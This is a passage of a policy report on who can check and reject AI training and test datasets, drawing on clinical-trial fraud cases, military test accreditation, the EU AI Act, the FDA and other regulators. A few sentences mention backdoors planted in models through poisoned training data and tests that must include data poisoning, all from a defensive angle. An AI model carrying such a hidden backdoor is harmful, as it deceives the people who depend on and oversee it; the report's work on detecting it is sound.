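The gap appears within each country, so the mix of countries can't explain it. Some of the numbers are very small, and most of the spreadsheets came from the later period, but Chinese researchers are unlikely to have suddenly become so much less honest in March 2019. Carlisle probably missed most of the false data when he had only averages to look at.

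Carlisle's definition of "false" data included wrong calculations and other errors that may have been honest, and he judged the trials himself, knowing where each came from. He considered 40 of the 153 trials (26%) so bad that a journal would have had to retract them. In the second period, he put 34 of the 108 trials with spreadsheets from the seven countries in this category, but only 1 of the 29 from elsewhere, even though 12 of those 29 contained some false data. He says he missed some problems until a second or third reading, so the true rates may be higher.

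Registration did little to identify the worst trials. Bramley and colleagues re-examined 209 of the trials and found that 33 of the 35 worst, all of which had patient-level data, had been on a public register, about the same proportion as the others. Although 93% of the 209 trials were on a register, only 79% had properly registered their main outcome and 5% their analysis. Registering a trial properly can stop researchers from switching outcomes, but it can't stop them from inventing patients to fit the registered plan.

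Other fields besides anaesthesia have this problem. According to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, a check of 374 trials in 18 reviews of pregnancy and childbirth research found 95 (25%) untrustworthy enough to exclude. Excluding them led to important changes in the conclusions or their implications in six of the reviews.

Most of these were probably academic trials without the monitors and inspectors that drug companies have to expect, so the rates could be much lower in drug applications. AI datasets are closer to the academic trials in this respect. A journal also has less power to get the data than a regulator, which can withhold its decision until the data arrive. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how the journal *Anaesthesia* emailed requests for patient-level data and code for every trial it sent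 for peer review from June 2023 to February 2024, and sent one reminder to authors who didn't answer.

### Surgisphere

In May 2020, The Lancet published an analysis of the supposed records of 96,032 COVID-19 patients at 671 hospitals. It linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were trying against COVID-19, to a higher risk of death. The World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of a large trial within days. The records came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose chief executive was one of the four authors. The New England Journal of Medicine had published another study based on the company's records earlier that month.

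Readers soon found that the Lancet paper reported 73 deaths in Australia by a date when the country had officially recorded 67. Surgisphere attributed the discrepancy to a hospital it had assigned to the wrong continent. Several Australian hospitals told The Guardian that they had not supplied any data. When the other authors arranged an independent review, Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing its agreements with hospitals. Both journals retracted the papers on 4 June. Carlisle notes that only one of the authors had been able to see the patient-level data.

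The missing safeguard was access to source records. The journals' reviewers had seen only tables and text, and could not check with a hospital that a particular patient existed. The studies were not trials, so the trial rules didn't apply, but the part of the guideline that takes effect in 2027 describes what a sponsor has to do with similar records. The sponsor should have agreements in writing that let regulators see both the patient-level data and the original files. If the records support an important conclusion, checking the database's general quality may not be enough, and the sponsor may need to confirm that particular events happened. If the owner of the records won't allow this, the sponsor should consult the regulator.

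Outsiders caught Surgisphere quickly because they could compare its data with the daily death counts that governments were publishing. There is no official count of retinal photographs to compare with a company's training set, so an approver should insist on access to the hospitals' records from the beginning and treat a contract that forbids it as a reason to refuse the data.

### A contract laboratory

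A right of access doesn't guarantee that a regulator will find fraud quickly. GVK Biosciences, in Hyderabad, India, ran studies for makers of generic medicines. Healthy volunteers took the generic and the original medicine at different times, and a laboratory compared the levels in their blood. In 2014, French inspectors visited the site and examined the volunteers' electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Tracings labelled as coming from different volunteers appeared to be from the same person. The inspectors found irregularities in all nine of the studies they checked.

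The EMA reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that had relied on studies from the site. In January 2015, it recommended suspending about 700 of them, while about 300 could stay on sale because other studies supported them. The manipulation seemed to have gone on for at least five years, during which the paperwork looked normal to the companies that commissioned the studies and the regulators that accepted them. The inspection caught it because someone compared the original tracings side by side, much as an approver would search a set of photographs for duplicates.

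EMA had no evidence that any of the medicines were harmful or ineffective, and the tracings were taken to protect the volunteers, not to compare the medicines. The company and the Indian government objected to the suspensions. EMA answered that the manipulation was so systematic, and involved so many staff, that it could not trust the site's other data. That reasoning is sound when the same people produce both kinds of record. If an approver found that a hospital had made up the ages of thousands of patients, it would have good reason to doubt the hospital's diagnoses too.

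The suspensions could have left patients without treatment, so national authorities were able to keep especially important medicines on sale while the companies produced new evidence. Regulators could work out which medicines to review because each medicine's file identified where its studies had taken place. The problem recurred in 2023, when EMA recommended suspending hundreds of generic medicines because of concerns about data from another Indian company, Synapse Labs.

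### Test sets and trials

A test set that a company collects specifically for testing can closely resemble a trial. The IDx-DR study already followed many of a trial's rules, and the rest would be easy to add. The retinal-software company could register its pass mark and its reasons for excluding photographs, keep an audit trail of every label, and lock the labels before running the software. If its graders then wanted to correct a label, the company would have to record why and report the score before and after the change.

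Many companies, including most of the device makers in Yuba and Iwasaki's list, test on data that already exist. These test sets are more like the hospital records in the second part of the guideline. The sponsor usually had no control over how staff collected such records, so it has to show that they are reliable (accurate, complete and traceable to their origin) and relevant to the question. Under EMA's text, sponsors can also vary the effort according to how much depends on the data. For the retinal software, an approver could trace every diseased patient in the test set to an original hospital file, but check only a sample of the 21,000 patients in the training set.

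However, a good test score is weaker evidence of benefit than a successful trial. In the tablet trial, researchers assign the tablet at random, so the two groups should be similar even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Any later difference in their eye health is probably due to the tablet. A test set doesn't protect against confounders in this way, and it shows only how often the software agrees with the graders. To learn whether the software saves anyone's sight, researchers would have to assign some clinics to use it and others not to, then follow the patients for years.

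The tablet's sponsor also collects new data for each trial, while a software company might reuse the same patients' data to test many versions of its product.

### Training sets and factories

Most training data are more like the ingredients of a medicine than like clinical-trial data, because they were not produced under a protocol to answer a question. Regulators control how companies make medicines as well as how they test them, partly because testing a tablet usually destroys it. A company can therefore test only a few tablets from each batch and has to rely on its ingredients and process for the rest.

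Product tests can also miss a contaminant that nobody is looking for. In 2008, American supplies of the blood thinner heparin contained a cheap substance that standard tests could not distinguish from the drug, and the FDA received reports of dozens of deaths. Tests of a trained model can similarly miss a backdoor planted through poisoned training data. Drug makers check suppliers, record which ingredients went into which batch and recall bad batches, and all three practices would be useful for training data.

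The analogy gives less support to a strict limit on bad data. A toxicologist can often work out how much of an impurity is safe, and a chemist can measure how much is in a tablet. Nobody can do the same for mislabelled photographs, because the harm depends on the kind of error as well as the number, and there is no reliable way to measure the errors' effect on the finished model.

A well-run drug factory makes nearly the same tablet every time, but two training runs on the same photographs can produce different models, so repeating the training process is also less reassuring. Once the developer has chosen a model, however, every copy is identical. Testing one copy is as good as testing them all, which removes one of the main reasons for regulating a factory so closely.

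In July 2025, the European Commission published draft rules for AI used in medicine factories, such as a model that checks vials for glass fragments. It took comments on the draft, Annex 22 to its manufacturing rules, until 7 October 2025, and the final text may differ. For tasks that could affect patients or the quality of a medicine, the draft allows only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input, which excludes large language models.

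Two of the draft's ten sections are about test data, and none is about training data. The test data should cover the full range of the intended use, including rare variations, with enough cases in each subgroup for reliable statistics. Several experts or a laboratory test might confirm the labels. The draft discourages artificially generated test data. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

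The rules on independence are stricter than those in most AI research. A manufacturer has to collect the test data after training or set them aside before training starts. It must keep them in a single protected place and log who opens them and how many times it has used them. If a vial was in the training set, a new picture of the same vial generally can't be in the test set. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the model. At a small firm where this is impossible, they can work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen the data.

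Although these regulators have much experience of controlling ingredients, they chose to concentrate on the test, perhaps because a factory can make as many test cases as it needs. It can put glass in 500 vials, for example, but the retinal-software company can't create 500 patients with a rare eye disease. When a test can't include enough of the dangerous cases, the approver has more reason to examine the training data.

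## How armed forces accredit test data

Armed forces are often short of dangerous test cases too. To test whether a new system will warn pilots of incoming missiles, an air force fires a few enemy missiles at drones and simulates the rest, because it can't fire hundreds at its own crews. A bad simulation could make a useless system look good, so the US Department of Defense requires somebody to approve each simulation, and the data in it, before relying on the results. The department has had written rules on this since 1996, and the current ones are in *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024).

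### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification means checking that a simulation matches its designers' specifications. Validation means finding out how accurately the simulation represents the real world for its intended use. If the designers specify the wrong top speed for a missile and the programmers enter that speed correctly, the simulation passes verification but should fail validation. Accreditation is the official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose.

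Under the instruction, an accreditation authority (an organisation or one person) may also approve a simulation's "associated data" for a specific use. This is very close to dataset approval, but the formal definition of accreditation mentions only models and simulations, and the required paperwork includes the data as part of the simulation's file.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets out the procedure for tests of whether a weapon is ready for combat. For the missile-warning system, it might go like this:

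1. The testers state the use, such as estimating how often the system detects one type of missile launched by day from 2 to 10 kilometres away.
2. They set the acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty they will tolerate. They might require simulated warning times to be within half a second of those from live firings.
3. The simulation's manager checks the code and compares the results with live firings under the same conditions. Firings that helped to build the simulation don't count.
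4. The manager documents the limits. If nobody fired a missile in fog, the file has to say so.
5. The testers' agency accepts or refuses the simulation for that use and records its decision.

Testers can make the runs that count only after the simulation is accredited, although a senior official can waive this rule for major programmes. Another programme that wants to use the simulation needs a new review for its own purpose. The military standard MIL-STD-3022 provides templates for the plans and reports. The file must identify the simulation's version and intended use, the criteria, and the sources and dates of the data.

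Where there are no live data, testers can compare the simulation with a more detailed one, consult experts or extrapolate from physical laws. When none of this is enough, the manual allows for refusing accreditation in those conditions.

The retinal-software company could use the same procedure if it lacked portable-camera pictures and made artificial ones by degrading its desktop photographs. An approver could photograph some patients with both cameras, run the software on the real and artificial portable pictures, and refuse the artificial ones if the results differed by more than a margin fixed beforehand. The approval shouldn't cover patients with cloudy lenses if none were included in this test.

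### Data about the enemy

A simulated foreign missile needs a speed, a heat signature and a guidance system, which the government that owns the real missile won't supply. The US Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately, so a programme manager can't make the test easier by assuming a slower missile. Another agency leads on terrain, and each service validates the representation of its own forces.

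Civilian approvers could divide the work in the same way. The retinal company has an interest in assuming that few village patients have cloudy lenses, so a public health agency would be a better source for that estimate.

When simulations all rely on the intelligence agency's estimate of a missile and that estimate is too low, they all contain the same error, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it. Retinal graders who all overlook the same small bleeds cause a similar problem, but an approver can order a better scan of the patient, whereas the agency may not learn of its error until somebody fires the missile in a war.

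### Who does the testing

The programme office, which manages a weapon's development, and its contractors carry out developmental testing to find faults and check whether the weapon meets its specifications. Each service also has an operational test agency outside the programme, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that operational testing assesses whether the weapon would be useful in combat.

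The operational testers still belong to the service that wants the weapon. Congress therefore created a third layer in 1983, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Lawmakers worried that the services were testing inadequately and that Congress wasn't getting the information it needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025).

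The Director keeps a list of programmes to oversee, approves their test strategies and analyses the results independently. A major weapon generally can't go into full production until operational testing is complete and the Director has reported on it. The Director can reject an inadequate test plan, but can't stop the department from buying a weapon that performed badly in testing.

### The American manual on AI

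In December 2024, the U.S. Department of Defense's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation issued rules for testing AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. Developers and testers share the third so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, hidden from the developers.

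The independent set can't share any item with the other three. It should represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, include conditions that the training data lack, and grow over time. The ban on shared items doesn't rule out near-duplicates, such as two frames from the same drone flight, so testers would need to keep all frames from a flight in the same set.

The programme manager must also give testers the training data, the accompanying records and the model's technical specifications, and the testers help to write this access into the contract. Test plans must explain how the training and tuning data relate to the test data, and which data are synthetic. Testers might judge whether a test set is adequate by measuring how much it differs from the training set and checking whether it contains the combinations of conditions found in real operations. Tests of how well a system survives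 attack must include data poisoning.

A "trusted agent" helps to build and maintain the test sets. The programme manager and the testers set up this role together, so the programme has some influence over who guards the data used to judge it. A civilian approver would do better to choose the agent without the programme's involvement.

Nobody has to approve the training set separately. Testers who find that it contains no night images can plan more night tests, but their report will assess the weapon rather than the dataset. The Director comes closest to approving a dataset when approving a test strategy, which must describe how the testers will develop and maintain the independent dataset.

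The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. The office plans to add them when methods for testing them mature.

### Britain's directive

The UK Ministry of Defence issued its own rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), in November 2024. The two countries use different names for similar sets of data.

| Use of the data | American name | British name |
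|---|---|---|
| The model learns from them | Training | Training |
| Developers use them to adjust the model or decide when to stop training | Validation | Test |
| Developers and testers both use them to measure the finished model | Test | No equivalent |
| A separate team uses them to measure the model | Independent test | Verification |

In both countries, developers can see the set called "test" data. If an approver asked a defence supplier whether it had kept its test data secret, an engineer could easily give a misleading answer without meaning to.

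Under the British directive, data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. "Balanced" can mean including extra examples of rare objects. "Accurate" includes using training data from sensors like those on the finished system. The specimen company's desktop photographs do not come from such sensors.

The directive requires staff to keep the training, test and verification data separate. They must also document the provenance of all training and test data, including data from third parties, partly to make sure that nobody has planted a vulnerability in the data. The directive recommends, but does not require, that they collect the verification data separately from the training data where possible.

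The ministry's cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the duties to monitor AI systems and reassess modified models don't yet translate into concrete contract terms. A supplier has much less reason to comply with a duty that isn't in its contract.

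### What testing has caught and missed

Two failures helped persuade Congress to create the Director's office. The Army sent the M16 rifle to Vietnam without adequate testing, and many rifles jammed in combat. This was partly because the Army had switched to a different gunpowder from the one used to develop the rifle, a change that meant earlier results no longer applied. The second failure was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that did badly in tests while the Army was already buying it. The defence secretary cancelled it in 1985, after the department had spent about $1.8 billion, because further tests convinced him it wasn't worth the remaining cost.

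Testing of the F-35 fighter, a more recent case, depended on an accredited simulator. Test ranges couldn't reproduce the dense air defences the aircraft might face, so the testers planned 64 simulated missions. The simulator took years longer than expected to build and validate, and the testers didn't finish the missions until September 2023. The department approved full-rate production in March 2024, by which time the manufacturer had built roughly 1,000 aircraft under the rules for early, "low-rate" production. Requiring a validated simulator made the test results more trustworthy but did little to slow purchases.

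According to Particle.news' *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's weapons-testing watchdog*, the Director has also used annual reports to challenge the Army's claim that a hypersonic weapon was ready and to document reliability and software faults in the F-35.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's test policies in December 2025. It made 13 recommendations, such as involving testers when a programme plans its purchases. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In August 2026, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to the defence secretary that the department and the services had not yet addressed any of the recommendations. Their letter was mainly about cuts to the Director's office (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

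### The cuts to the Director's office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his memo, in which he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy weapons quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

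Former officials who spoke to Defense One for *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might make the office's second opinions worse but might not harm safety, since the services would still do the testing. Sources in Albon's *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) said the cuts were at least partly a response to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system.

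GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results a year later. The office had gone from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It oversaw 173 programmes, down from 265. Some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The number of programmes per civilian employee still rose from about 2.5 to almost 6.

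Staff told GAO that they were now overseeing programmes in fields they didn't know well, which made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented flaws. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the department had stopped work on the contract with the company that stored it. A dataset approver should keep its own copy of anything it may need to recheck.

Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that GAO found a higher risk of flawed weapons reaching troops but no confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case after one year is limited reassurance, since weapons take a long time to reach troops and a smaller office is less likely to notice their flaws.

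GAO also looked at the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons. Some of the Director's staff feared that the services could use it to avoid operational testing. As of February 2026, the Director's office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on this route.

On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The department called this a security measure. POGO found in August that the files were still online for anyone who knew their addresses, and published its own list of links. Federal law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified annual report, and POGO argues that another law requires the department to post it online. Removing the links probably keeps little from foreign governments, because the reports had been public for years, but it makes the reports harder for American voters to find.

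### Faster adoption of AI

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy called for the department to deploy leading commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that could waive internal requirements that slow projects down. The strategy treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned models. This argument has some merit, since soldiers can also die when a useful system arrives too late.

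But 30 days is very little time to build an independent test set, and the developer of a commercial model may refuse to share its training data. The 2024 manual is itself an internal requirement and excludes generative AI, so a large language model could come into use without any of the manual's data checks.

### What a civilian approver could copy

Accepting data for only one use would work well outside the armed forces. Reviewing the data for a second use should take less work than the first review, because the approver would already have the file and need to examine only what had changed.

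Recording who accepted the labels, and on what evidence, would also help investigators if the labels later turned out to be wrong. But it may make officials too cautious, because people are more likely to blame them for approving bad data than for delaying good software.

Civilian approvers should also use testers from outside the team that built the product. The Director's experience suggests that legal independence isn't enough if somebody else controls the budget. Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job, but Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department wasn't meeting this requirement.

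The military's bargaining power is harder to copy. The Department of Defense is often a weapon's main customer, so it can make access to training data a condition of the contract. The retinal company might sell to hundreds of clinics, none important enough to demand its photographs. A legislature or a large buyer, such as a national health service, would have to require access.

Civilian approvers should not copy military secrecy. Military testers have to protect any report that reveals a weakness an enemy could exploit, and under the British rules a model trained on secret data must be at least as secret as the data. A civilian approver has to protect patients' privacy and some trade secrets, but it should publish the limits doctors need to know about, such as a tendency to miss disease behind cloudy lenses.

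Armed forces also rely on simulation because they have few real cases. A warning system that detects all ten missiles in a live test could still miss up to 26% of missiles in general (the upper 95% confidence limit). Clinics see diabetic patients every day, so an approver of medical software can ask for hundreds of real cases before release and check the software against more afterwards. That approver should therefore be slower than a military tester to accept simulated data.

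## Who can reject a dataset today

Outside the armed forces, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to letting somebody reject an AI system because of its training data. Regulators elsewhere mostly judge the finished product and treat the data as evidence about it. They differ in who makes the decision, what that person may see, what standard applies, and whether bad data alone can keep a product off the market.

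### Refusal under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most medical software that diagnoses disease. Before selling such a system, a company must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets those requirements. Some companies do the assessment themselves, while others must apply to a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out these assessments. Many notified bodies are private companies, and the applicant chooses which body to use and normally pays it.

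The procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the notified body access to the full training, tuning and test sets as far as its task requires, through a remote connection if appropriate. The body can ask the company for more evidence or more tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the company's tests don't satisfy it. It can also visit the company's premises and test the system again during later audits.

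Access to the trained model is harder to get. The notified body must first exhaust every other reasonable way of checking the system, then give reasons for its request. An assessor of the retinal software could therefore regrade 500 of the company's photographs fairly early, but might have to justify asking for a copy of the model. By contrast, developers of large language models usually let outside evaluators test the model but not search its training data.

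If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. If the system fails because of its training data, the company must also retrain it before applying again. For example, if an assessor discovered that students had guessed thousands of the training labels, the company would have to correct the labels and train a new model. Adding a warning to the instructions or running a larger test wouldn't be enough.

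The retraining rule doesn't suit every fault. The example company has no training pictures from the portable camera, and could solve this by offering the software for desktop cameras only. But Annex VII, read literally, would still require retraining if the notified body refused the certificate, so the company would do better to narrow the intended use before the decision. The rule doesn't cover a bad test set, which the company can replace without changing the model.

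Even this power is not dataset approval, because the certificate covers the system trained on the data. If a second company trained its own software on the same photographs, its assessor would have to examine them again.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the Act requires the datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. The company must keep track of where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned them, and what it assumed they measured. It must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and try to correct them.

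The duty to examine assumptions could catch some serious mistakes. The American algorithm predicted patients' costs when hospitals wanted to know their medical needs. It assumed that costs reflect needs, the kind of assumption a company would have to state and defend under Article 10.

But Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds. An assessor has to decide whether 118 diseased patients are enough for a test set, or whether a 6% error rate in the labels is too high. Without a finished technical standard, two notified bodies could easily reach different decisions about the same photographs. Standards should eventually make these decisions more consistent. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, assessors presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on dataset quality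 and governance. They missed the original April 2025 deadline, and that October they were aiming to have the main AI standards available by the end of 2026.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also changed the rules on sensitive data. The retinal company may need data on patients' ethnicity to check whether its software works equally well for different ethnic groups, but EU privacy law normally restricts the use of this data. The Act already had an exception for checking bias in high-risk systems. The omnibus moved that exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems.

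No other party may have access to the sensitive data that a company processes under the exception in Article 4a, and the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Neither Article 4a nor Annex VII explains how these rules fit with the notified body's right to full access. A company that follows the deletion rule could leave the assessor unable to repeat the bias check.

Smaller companies can now submit simplified technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. Notified bodies can still ask to see the datasets.

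### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 determines which high-risk systems a notified body assesses and which ones their developers can assess themselves. The omnibus postponed the requirements, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026 or August 2027.

| Type of system | Example | Who checks the data before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products listed in Section A of Annex I | Retinal software | Usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
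| Biometric systems | Software that picks out faces in a crowd | The developer if it fully applies harmonised standards, otherwise usually a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses listed in Annex III | Software that ranks emergency calls | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Products listed in Section B of Annex I | Cars, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the law for that sector names | Article 10 does not apply directly |

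The retinal company would follow the ordinary procedure for medical devices, which normally requires a notified body for diagnostic software. Article 43 adds Annex VII's rules on access to data, further testing and retraining.

The third row is harder to defend on safety grounds. Someone could die if software that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack at the back of the queue, yet the software's developer decides whether the data are good enough. EU legislators reasoned that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety, so they limited the certifiers' role elsewhere, at least at first. Once such a system is on sale, national authorities can demand the datasets and order the company to withdraw it, but by then it may already have hurt someone.

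For biometric systems, late standards could increase outside review. If no harmonised standards exist by December 2027, developers can't use them to avoid review by a notified body. These bodies would then have to examine more systems with less guidance.

A company building a self-driving car for Europe is subject to vehicle rules instead of Article 10, although the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when writing new ones. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so industrial robots are now treated the same way. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B too. The assessor of the retinal software would then lose the explicit right to see its training data, unless legislators wrote a similar right into medical-device law.

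The requirements for medical devices could also weaken without such a move. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where companies can skip parts of the AI Act because a product law already gives equal or better protection. EU medical-device law requires clinical evidence but has no detailed rules on training sets, so dropping Article 10 on these grounds would be hard to justify.

### Assessors and products already on the market

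Notified bodies that already work under a product law can assess AI systems in that field if authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028. About 50 organisations were notified bodies for medical devices in 2025, but the number with staff who can check datasets matters more than the total. An organisation with long experience of hip implants may employ nobody who can search 82,000 photographs for duplicate patients.

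Many products will never go through this process, because the requirements apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company that starts selling retinal software in July 2028 could avoid Article 10 for as long as it avoids significant design changes, which gives it a reason to launch early and delay improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

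### The FDA and weak training data

The FDA authorises devices, not datasets. Its Federal Register notice describes the documents it wants from companies to support its evaluation of safety and effectiveness. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

Under this approach, a good test result can make up for a weak training set. Suppose the specimen company trained its software only on desktop photographs, but in a sealed test in village clinics the software detects 90% of cases with the portable camera. The FDA could reasonably clear it. A European notified body would have to ask whether the training set was sufficiently representative of village clinics, and might refuse the certificate even though the software passed the test.

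The American approach is better for patients if the test is thorough, because retraining would delay the software and might not improve it, but the European approach is better if the test includes too few dangerous cases. In the specimen company's test set, only four diseased patients had cloudy lenses and sat in bright rooms, so a good overall score would be almost no evidence that the software works for such patients. An assessor who looked at the training set could at least find out whether it included any.

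The FDA can still obtain a lot of detail by withholding clearance until the company provides it. It can also disregard data it doesn't trust. In May 2025, it announced that it would reject all study data from two Chinese laboratories that tested medical devices, over concerns about the data's reliability. These were not AI datasets, but the decision blocked any application that depended on them until the company supplied acceptable evidence from elsewhere. Under a 1991 policy, the FDA can also stop reviewing a company's applications if it finds a pattern of fraud or untrue statements.

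### What American companies have tested

Public records suggest that the FDA has often accepted narrow tests. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the agency's summaries of 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. The companies had tested 126 of them only retrospectively, on data that already existed. Only 37 of the 130 summaries (28%) reported a test at more than one site, and 8 of those reported only two. The prospective trial of IDx-DR in primary care clinics was therefore unusual.

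A larger study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), reviewed the summaries for 691 devices and found that they often left out basic facts. They gave no study design for 47% of the devices, no training-set size for 53%, and no demographic information for more than 95%.

Both studies relied on what the FDA published, but the agency's reviewers may have seen much more. The gaps still matter to a doctor choosing between products, because she can't tell whether the patients in a test resembled her own.

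Better guidance might lead companies to submit more consistent evidence. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices is still unfinished. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only in the second tier, among documents the agency would publish if it had the resources. It is now a top priority, and Taylor reports that the agency also plans a first draft of guidance on generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) had asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Even the final version of the 2025 guidance won't be binding, so a company could still offer different evidence about its data.

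### American cars and frontier models

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal official has to approve a self-driving car's training data, or the car itself, before the car goes on sale, though some states require permits for driverless operation. The federal road safety regulator can investigate and order a recall afterwards. Bad data would therefore stop deployment only if the company found the problem or the cars started making mistakes on the road.

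An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable general-purpose models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing in practice. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

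The order covers access to models. It is unclear whether officials can also ask for training data, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, The Information reported. Officials can run many tests on a model in thirty days, but the tests could still miss a backdoor. A record of where the training data came from could at least show which sources to search.

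### Dataset standards in China and South Korea

China has standards specifically for medical datasets. YY/T 1833.2 sets general requirements for datasets used with AI medical devices, and YY/T 1949-2024 is a newer dataset standard. The "T" means they are recommended, so a company can depart from them. They are separate from China's standard for generative AI services, which deals mainly with harmful content in training data.

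China's National Medical Products Administration decides whether a device can go on sale. In its 2022 guideline on reviewing AI devices, it asks companies how they collected and labelled their data. A voluntary standard can carry some weight in such a review if officials expect the company to explain every departure from it. Officials also don't have to rely only on the company's own file, because the government laboratory that built the standardised retinal test set can run different companies' software on the same images. This could expose a model that performs badly, but a good score on the laboratory's images wouldn't show that the company's training data were sound.

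South Korea has a system for certifying data rather than products. A law on promoting the data industry, in force since April 2022, lets the government designate organisations to certify data quality. Because the certificate applies to the dataset, the owner can show it to many potential buyers, who then have less to check themselves.

Certification is voluntary, however, so if the certifier turned down the specimen company's desktop photographs, the company could still ask South Korea's medical-device regulator to authorise the software. A certificate of general quality also wouldn't show that the photographs suit village clinics. It would be most useful as the first stage of an approval, since an approver could skip the routine checks and concentrate on whether the data suit the intended use.

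### Britain's plans

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices. Approved bodies, the British counterpart of notified bodies, assess the riskier devices before sale. Manufacturers of devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, can declare for themselves that their devices meet the rules. Britain also accepts many devices with European certification, so a European notified body's decision about a dataset can affect British patients.

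In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent advisory group, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission found that companies themselves place many AI products in Class I, which leaves the risks and benefits poorly understood. It thought some of these products might need more oversight before use. At present, a company can sell a Class I product without showing its data to an outside assessor.

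The Commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026. The government accepted all of them the following month (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026), but it has so far set out only initial next steps for most of the work.

The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a proposal for staged authorisation, which the agency compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Health services would first use a new model under close supervision, and the company would get fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. This could help when the test data are too limited to support a firm decision. The retinal company might start in three clinics where a specialist regrades every photograph, including those of patients the software has cleared. Within a year, it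 could have data on dozens of diseased patients with cloudy lenses instead of a handful.

The supervision would have to be real, because patients at those clinics would in effect supply the missing test data. The company would also need to keep photographs used for the final decision out of further training.

The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of devices in use, arguing that existing rules suit products that change little and are easier to assess at a single point in time. AI software can change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to the next. Monitoring would catch drift that checks before sale cannot prevent, but it requires staff. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, which supported the Commission's research, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service has the capacity and skills for it.

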